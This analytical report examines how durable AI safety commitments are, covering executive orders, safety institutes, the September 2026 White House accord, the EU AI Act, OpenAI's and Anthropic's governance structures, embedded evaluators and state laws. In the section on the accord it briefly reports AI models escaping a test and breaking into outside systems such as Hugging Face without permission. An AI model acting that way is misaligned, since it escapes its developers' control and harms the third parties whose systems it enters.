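Governments are the obvious candidates to enforce the shared limit on AI capabilities that would need enforcing. Most people can't inspect a model or stop its release, so they put pressure on developers mainly by electing officials who can. But officials also make promises about AI that nobody can force them to keep.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration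 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). The department fully lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations.

The department used export controls, a power Congress had already delegated to it, so it could take a model off the market faster than any boycott or lawsuit could. It had not promised anyone that it would do so. The public gained no similar power, because officials chose the standard, negotiated the remedy and ended the restriction in private.

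Some government commitments are easier to undo than others. The ranking below, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement based on legal procedure.

| Form | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Accord or summit declaration | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing formal, since the parties can just stop acting on it |
| Agency without a statute of its own | The US AI Safety Institute | A decision by the head of its department, or a smaller budget |
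| Executive order | Biden's order of 2023 | A president's signature |
| Agency rule | A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 | Usually public notice, comments and reasons that a court can review |
| Statute | The EU AI Act | A new law |

Politics can change this order. A law may go unenforced, as the Fifteenth Amendment did in the American South, while an agency survives because officials find it useful.

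### Biden's executive order

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Part of it was binding on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they were protecting the model and the results of their safety tests. No known model had needed that much computing at the time.

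Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote or hearing and did not have to show that the reports were useless. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July, so developers had six months' warning that the reporting duty might end. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. A finished rule would have taken longer to withdraw, although Congress can cancel recent rules by a simple majority.

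The franchise-extension model does not describe this reversal well. In that model, a single elite stays in power and breaks its word when the threat passes. Biden did not break his word, but voters replaced his party with one that had openly promised to end the policy, and few of them voted because of AI. A democratic government's commitments can lapse through the same elections that give the public its leverage.

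### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards for them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before release. Congress had never established the institute by law, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change its purpose in June 2025 without congressional approval. He renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist what he considered burdensome regulation abroad.

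An administration hostile to AI regulation extended its predecessor's testing programme. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A theory based only on fading pressure would not predict this. Officials worried about cyberattacks and Chinese competition probably wanted the test results for themselves. Self-interest similarly led the British Tories to accept the 1832 Reform Act once they needed the support of the new voters.

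That kind of protection covers only work that officials want. The centre has no power to block a release, and a later commerce secretary could change its remit again. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the centre a basis in statute, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The sponsors had not formally introduced it when Mintz wrote in July.

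Britain has followed a similar course. Its institute, also founded in 2023 without a statute, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but more than a year later it had not published a bill.

### The review framework that nobody published

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR noted reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The weaker version Trump signed in June gave officials 60 days to design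 a voluntary pre-release review of new models.

On 4 August, officials showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

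Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents. The review reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which their own staff would reportedly have limited access to it. The framework seems to exclude models that anyone can download.

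There are reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published list of the hacking tests a model must pass could help a developer train for the tests or help an attacker. Those reasons don't justify hiding which companies have agreed to take part or whether they submitted a particular model. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has skipped a review, so they can't organize public pressure over it.

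The framework may still constrain developers. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company that released a powerful model without a review would have to consider whether the Commerce Department might shut it down. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration, and released it publicly on 9 July. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but pointed to the systems that support it, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained to Nolan of a "de facto licensing regime".

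So the framework is a weak promise to the public but possibly an effective means of government control. How officials use it will depend on their aims, and safety is only one of them. Mintz also described a memorandum, issued by Trump on 5 June, that requires companies to be unable to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without prior government approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. A developer that wanted to keep its own limits on military use would have reason to fear the government that also reviews its models for safety.

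### The accord and the bill on 29 September

The September accord followed a summer in which AI models broke into other companies' systems. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mascellino reported that by late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacks.

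By then, some of the industry's leaders were asking for rules. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described their increasingly urgent warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. But on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

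Later that day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He requested unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, as Belmore (2026) noted in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Cruz objected. The White House then released the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) set out the main terms of the bill, which differ from the accord's as follows:

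| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, which agreed to meet regularly and develop them | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Checks on models | Internal controls, a company team that checks them and an outside auditor | Government access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Who hears about problems | A committee of independent directors | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
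| Enforcement | No stated penalty | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |

The accord's four layers of control are the controls themselves, the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee. They cover risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, both during training and after release. As written, this is broader than a review just before launch, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. But every layer is either part of the company or paid by it. When asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because "they're outstanding people."

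Cruz objected that the bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for independent judges and wanted any federal standard to deal with conflicting state laws. None of these reasons involved the accord. Opposition did not follow party lines exactly, since another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing in an article published the same day.

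### Was the accord a temporary concession?

In several respects, the accord resembles the payments an elite makes in the franchise-extension model. It came after alarming incidents and five weeks before an election. It changed nobody's formal power, and its signatories can abandon it without legal penalty. Duball described it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. The companies also had reason to expect more pressure soon. Three days later, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

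Cruz had blocked Warner's bill before the accord, and the broader talks had stalled before the executives reached the White House, so the accord did not stop either one. If it has weakened the case for a law, the effect would have to appear later, for example in senators citing the accord as a reason to wait.

It is also unclear who was conceding what to whom. In the model, a single elite makes concessions to avoid losing control. Here, the president opposed a law, while some of the companies it would restrict were calling for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. Basu reported that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The accord therefore makes more sense as a concession from the government to worried voters, with the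 companies left to do whatever it requires. That may be little extra work, since some of them were already taking or had promised several of the steps.

A more favourable reading is that companies can start on an accord immediately, whereas Congress might take years to agree on a law. The companies' experience with auditors might also show legislators what to require. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left questions open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). This reading would be stronger if the accord named a date or condition for moving to a law.

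The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. By the same date, each "will aim to" have a committee of independent directors review its compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

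The new dates could reflect either a sincere commitment or continuing pressure. Officials had little reason to return to the accord a month after the vote if it had been only a gesture for the election. But Democrats had won the midterms, the new Congress meets in January, and the companies and officials at the December meeting were also discussing weaknesses that AI had found in widely used cryptography.

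The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has announced its timetable by December 31. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the standards the company adopts a month later require anything of it. The franchise-extension model predicts that follow-up will weaken if Congress again fails to pass a law and a few months go by without a serious incident. If the companies and the White House instead tighten the terms during such a period, its prediction will have been wrong in this case.

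### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

International declarations are even easier to abandon than the accord, because no single government is responsible for following up on them. This series of declarations began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

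| Statement | Governments that signed | What was dated or measurable | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A promise to meet again in 2024 | The Seoul summit, and support for an international scientific report |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk, for discussion before the next summit | No common thresholds at the next summit |
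| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the United States or Britain | No limits or deadlines for dangerous capabilities | A summit in India |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States, Britain and China | Voluntary cooperation, with no limits on models | Too recent to judge |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six, including France and Canada | Shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines | Too recent to judge |

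Governments kept the promises that were easiest to keep. They held the summits, and the scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in full in January 2025 and again in 2026. The report had a staff paid for by Britain and an expected publication date. The thresholds, which would have helped governments recognize when a developer had gone too far, also had an expected date but no named chair or British-funded staff.

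The change between the Seoul and Paris summits took nine months, too little time for governments' views of AI's dangers to have changed much, but the United States had a new administration. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The French hosts also wanted to attract investment and had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and public services. Public concern had not collapsed, so officials seem to have shifted because they had come to see AI as a race, rather than because voters had lost interest.

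More countries signed as the declarations required less, which is a reason not to judge a declaration by its number of signatures. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had fewer signatories but was no firmer. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk. The incidents of 2026 seem to have revived governments' interest in safety statements without making the statements more binding.

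### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, is the main test of whether a statute holds up better. Since 2 August 2025 it has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

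The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral committed to the code, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta refused it altogether, according to *The Week in AI Governance*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Meta must still prove compliance in some other way, whereas a company that declines to sign a voluntary accord has no such obligation.

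The postponed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls safety equipment. In early July 2025, the chief executives of ASML, Airbus and other large European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," as quoted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

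On 19 November 2025, less than five months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to move most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

European companies had complained about costs, the leaders of France and Germany supported a delay, and Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American firms. The Commission also gave a practical reason, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. This was true and would have justified some delay even without lobbying. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the package, but they had less to offer or threaten than the industry and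 governments pushing for it.

The people most exposed to the delay are job applicants, borrowers and others who seldom know that an AI system has assessed them, so they are poorly placed to organise. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, perhaps because they had already taken effect and most leading developers had spent money on complying. The high-risk duties had not taken effect, so their opponents still had time to act, as with land reform in Chile.

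Even so, undoing part of this statute took a public proposal, about six months of negotiation and the consent of two EU institutions. If they had not agreed by August 2026, the original duties would have applied. In Washington, by contrast, a deadlock leaves developers with only the accord.

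## Boards, trusts and outside evaluators: what they can stop

The White House accord lets developers hire the auditors and appoint the directors who check their AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up bodies with a stronger claim to independence. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and both companies have let outside evaluators see unreleased work. These arrangements resemble an extension of the vote only if outsiders gain the power to make at least one decision that insiders can't override. They lack that power if management can outvote, dismiss or ignore them.

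### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had very strong formal power in 2023. It controlled the for-profit company that Altman ran, while Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no direct say in how OpenAI was run, as Silicon UK reported. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and nobody else had the authority to reverse their decision.

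Altman was back four days after the board dismissed him. Stokel-Walker attributes his return to a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had formal power over OpenAI, but the staff had more power in practice because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of the staff had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. The directors could still have let the staff leave. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would then have done the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so the board had little to gain by holding out.

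The directors also gave the public only a vague explanation, which left legislators, customers and campaigners with nothing specific to defend. An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and OpenAI said it had not come from concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. Staff might accept a delay to one product more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive. But a board that cannot uphold its choice of chief executive may struggle to enforce other unpopular decisions.

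### The conditions set by Delaware and California

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. When the restructuring was completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and Microsoft received about 27%.

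The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete the deal without a lawsuit, and they used it to obtain lasting conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
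- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more foundation director had to be independent of it.
- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is more practical than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Its weakness is that nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Two independent directors can challenge a decision, but the others can outvote them.

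The attorneys general are the only outsiders in this arrangement whose authority does not come from OpenAI. The company cannot dismiss them, and they can go to court if it breaks the terms it agreed to. But they supervise its structure and do not review each model, so they might learn of a dangerous release only after it had happened. Both are elected, and a future attorney general could take less interest.

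In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Dividing the work among several groups may bring safety testing closer to the people who build the models. It may also leave nobody clearly responsible for reporting safety problems to the committee, which cannot halt a release over a danger it doesn't know about.

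### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It described its structure as "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had filed for the sale in October. The structure divides votes among five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with a combined 49.9% |
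| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats requires additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' share decides who fills the other three. If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon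 Musk*).

The trustees choose one another by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, so management can't replace them when their terms end. Anthropic pays them but gives them no equity or share of its profits, so they gain nothing from a rising share price. However, Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the public has never had a vote on any of them. The current four are a former central banker, a physicist who advises on national security, the head of a national security think tank and the head of a global health charity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

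Sources disagree on whether the trust can stop a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to halt company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the October filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible only if the trust acts through the board. It would have to persuade its four directors to block the release, or replace them with people who would, and those directors would then have to make the chief executive, Dario Amodei, comply. That might work against a long-running policy, but a model can be released before the trustees have found a new director.

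The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. One of its four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the three directors the trust had not chosen, so management would have won a vote that split along those lines.

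Ordinary investors have almost no formal say. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". This protects the company both from shareholders who want faster releases and from those who want more caution. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation, unlike the public, can sue to make its directors balance profit against the company's public purpose, if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. A campaign group could in theory buy enough shares to sue, but judges give directors wide discretion in how they strike the balance.

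Suppliers have actual power through their contracts. Zinner put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, enough to cover that year's bills even with no revenue. Directors could probably afford to pause for a few months, but a pause of several years would be much harder, whoever had the votes.

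### Who can overrule the trust

Amending Anthropic's charter to remove the trust's power would be difficult. In Delaware, the board must propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and holders of a class of shares get a separate vote if the change would harm their rights. The trust elects most of the board and owns the only Class T share, so it could resist at both stages. Before the public offering, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes, as loops found.

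The trust's original terms also included what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, which let large majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rose as the trust gained seats. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts one of the later thresholds at 85% of voting power. The trust agreement is private, so outsiders could not check all the conditions.

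After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. On that reading, the power to amend has shifted from outside investors towards the people who run the company, which probably makes the trust safer from Wall Street. But at OpenAI, the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's trust tried to remove Amodei over a safety dispute, its opponents might be the same people who could change its powers.

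Overriding the trust would still be slow and difficult, though not impossible. Founders and employees would have to agree with each other and act openly, and some of Anthropic's staff joined because of its promises about safety. The trust's position should also become stronger as founders leave, because once the founders' share lapses, they will no longer have a guaranteed majority of general votes.

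### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mostly with what a company chose to send them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

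In early 2026 METR examined several developers at the same time, with access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report. It could state its conclusions in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it could include only the non-public information that the companies approved, which gave them control over much of the evidence.

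The arrangements of late 2026 go further. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines their internal workings.

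| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Power to halt a release | None | None |

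Both companies have reasons to want redactions. METR disclosed two of its own security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But "confidential" can cover almost anything a company has not published, so OpenAI's right to redact appears broader than Anthropic's. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction. If a report appears two months after a model's release, customers may already depend on the model and journalists may have turned to other stories.

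An evaluator that a company can dismiss at short notice has reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody threatens it. No statute requires Anthropic to keep METR as an evaluator, or OpenAI to keep any of the four groups. If either company let an agreement lapse, the evaluators would have to rely on public protest to regain access. Evaluators would be better protected if a company had to explain publicly why it ended an agreement and they could still publish what they had already found.

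METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Losing access to one company would therefore hurt its work but not bankrupt it. Its donors, like voters, could still lose interest over time.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners keep most of their findings secret, but they work for an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can publish what it finds but has no such power. Mowshowitz noted that embedded evaluators are the one part of Anthropic's plans for pacing AI development that the company will adopt without its rivals, and a company gives up much less control by admitting observers than by giving outsiders the power to stop its work.

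### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators rely on employees to explain what they find, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was.

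The three researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

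Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator. The public evidence doesn't show how serious any breach was. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month, which counts against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out, but by then it was also under pressure to show that it wasn't doing so.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said a major reason for his firing was a memo about weak security he had shared with board members. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

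Whatever OpenAI's motives, its remaining staff now have reason to be careful. The three researchers said they feared that the way the company talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. California law protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to government authorities or to people with authority inside the company, but a private evaluator is neither. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably tell METR less than it is entitled to hear. METR's report will have no redaction to show that anything is missing.

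### Veto and voice

The table shows whether each body has a veto, which stops a release unless someone overrides it, or only a voice, which gives other people a reason to stop it. The judgements in the last column are this report's own.

| Body | Who appoints and removes its members | Who pays | Veto or voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board, most of whose members also sat on the company's board in 2025 | OpenAI's own organisations | A direct veto over releases, held mostly by people close to the company |
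| Anthropic's trust | The trustees themselves | Anthropic | An indirect veto through four directors, which founders and employees may be able to override |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Voters | Taxpayers | Can enforce OpenAI's conditions in court, usually after the event |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with Anthropic controlling access | Mainly donors | Voice, with narrow redactions |
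| The four assessors at OpenAI | Each group, with OpenAI controlling access | Mainly donors or investors | Voice, with redactions and possible delays |

None of these bodies fully gives outsiders a decision that insiders can't override. The attorneys general come closest, but they decide whether OpenAI has kept to its terms, not whether a model is safe. OpenAI's committee has the most power over a release but is the least independent of the people it oversees. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but less directly involved in release decisions. The US government's testing centre, like the evaluators, can advise but can't stop a release.

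An evaluator's published report deters a developer from breaking a promise only if outsiders are likely enough to act on it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose, as in the first example of this report, that a developer loses 10 units by keeping a promise, and that outsiders can make it lose 30 for breaking it. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluator's report reveals the breach, and *a* the chance that outsiders then act on it. The developer expects to lose 30*ra* by breaking its promise, so the evaluator deters it only if *ra* is at least one third.

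If the evaluator can publish nearly everything and *r* is 0.9, outsiders must act at least 37% of the time to hold the developer to its promise. If redactions reduce *r* to 0.5, they must act at least 67% of the time, and if *r* falls below a third, even acting every time is not enough. Even if the report is perfect, when outsiders act on only one report in ten, the developer expects to lose no more than 3 units and breaks the promise.

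When no one outside the company is paying attention, an evaluator's findings matter only if people inside it act on them. Some managers will fix a danger once they know about it, but others will need to be forced, so it matters who else receives the report. The nuclear industry's inspectors had influence because a regulator could act on their findings. METR's findings could have similar influence during a period of public indifference if OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees received them unredacted before a model's release and were prepared to use their powers.

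## Which designs would still bind if public leverage fell

Suppose an AI developer promises not to release any model above a stated danger threshold until an outside auditor has examined it. If the promise appears only on the developer's website, the developer can delete it. But the same promise could go into a statute, a prospectus, a contract, a bond, a company charter or a licence, each of which gives someone else a way to enforce it.

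If public attention fell to nothing, journalists would stop covering safety tests, voters would care about other things, and customers would buy on price. A developer's safety promise would then hold only if somebody still had a motive to enforce it, information about breaches, the legal standing to act, and enough power to stop a release or make it unprofitable. The developer would also have to lose something by getting the rule repealed.

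A rule's default matters too, because an inattentive official does nothing. A rule that requires an official's signature before release would still hold the model back in that case, while one that allows release unless somebody objects would not. Officials can sign carelessly, but the developer at least has to ask them. Hardly anyone has tried these designs on an AI safety pledge, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from other fields.

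### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. This applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act, published as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, borrows much of California's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

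| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the framework | Allowed, if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
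| Who can sue for penalties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with developers paying its costs |

Neither act requires an outside audit. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches outside assessment, and a developer could write that it uses auditors when it sees fit. But if the developer promises in its framework to have models audited before release, it breaks the law by releasing an unaudited one.

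The developer can still withdraw the promise without anyone's approval by rewriting the framework. As the acts stand, a company could apparently change its framework, release the model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. It would have to summarise the role of outside evaluators in a report published with the model, so anyone who looked could find out, but few people would look if the public were indifferent.

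California's legislators considered a firmer rule in an earlier version of the bill, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It would have required yearly independent audits of developers' compliance from 2030, a date a California State Assembly committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments. The smallest company the act covers makes $1 million in revenue in less than 18 hours, and a company with a hundred times its revenue makes that much in under 11 minutes.

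### How the California law has worked so far

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law and its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and no penalty appears to have followed. Vague wording protects a company under a law like this because the state has to prove what the company promised.

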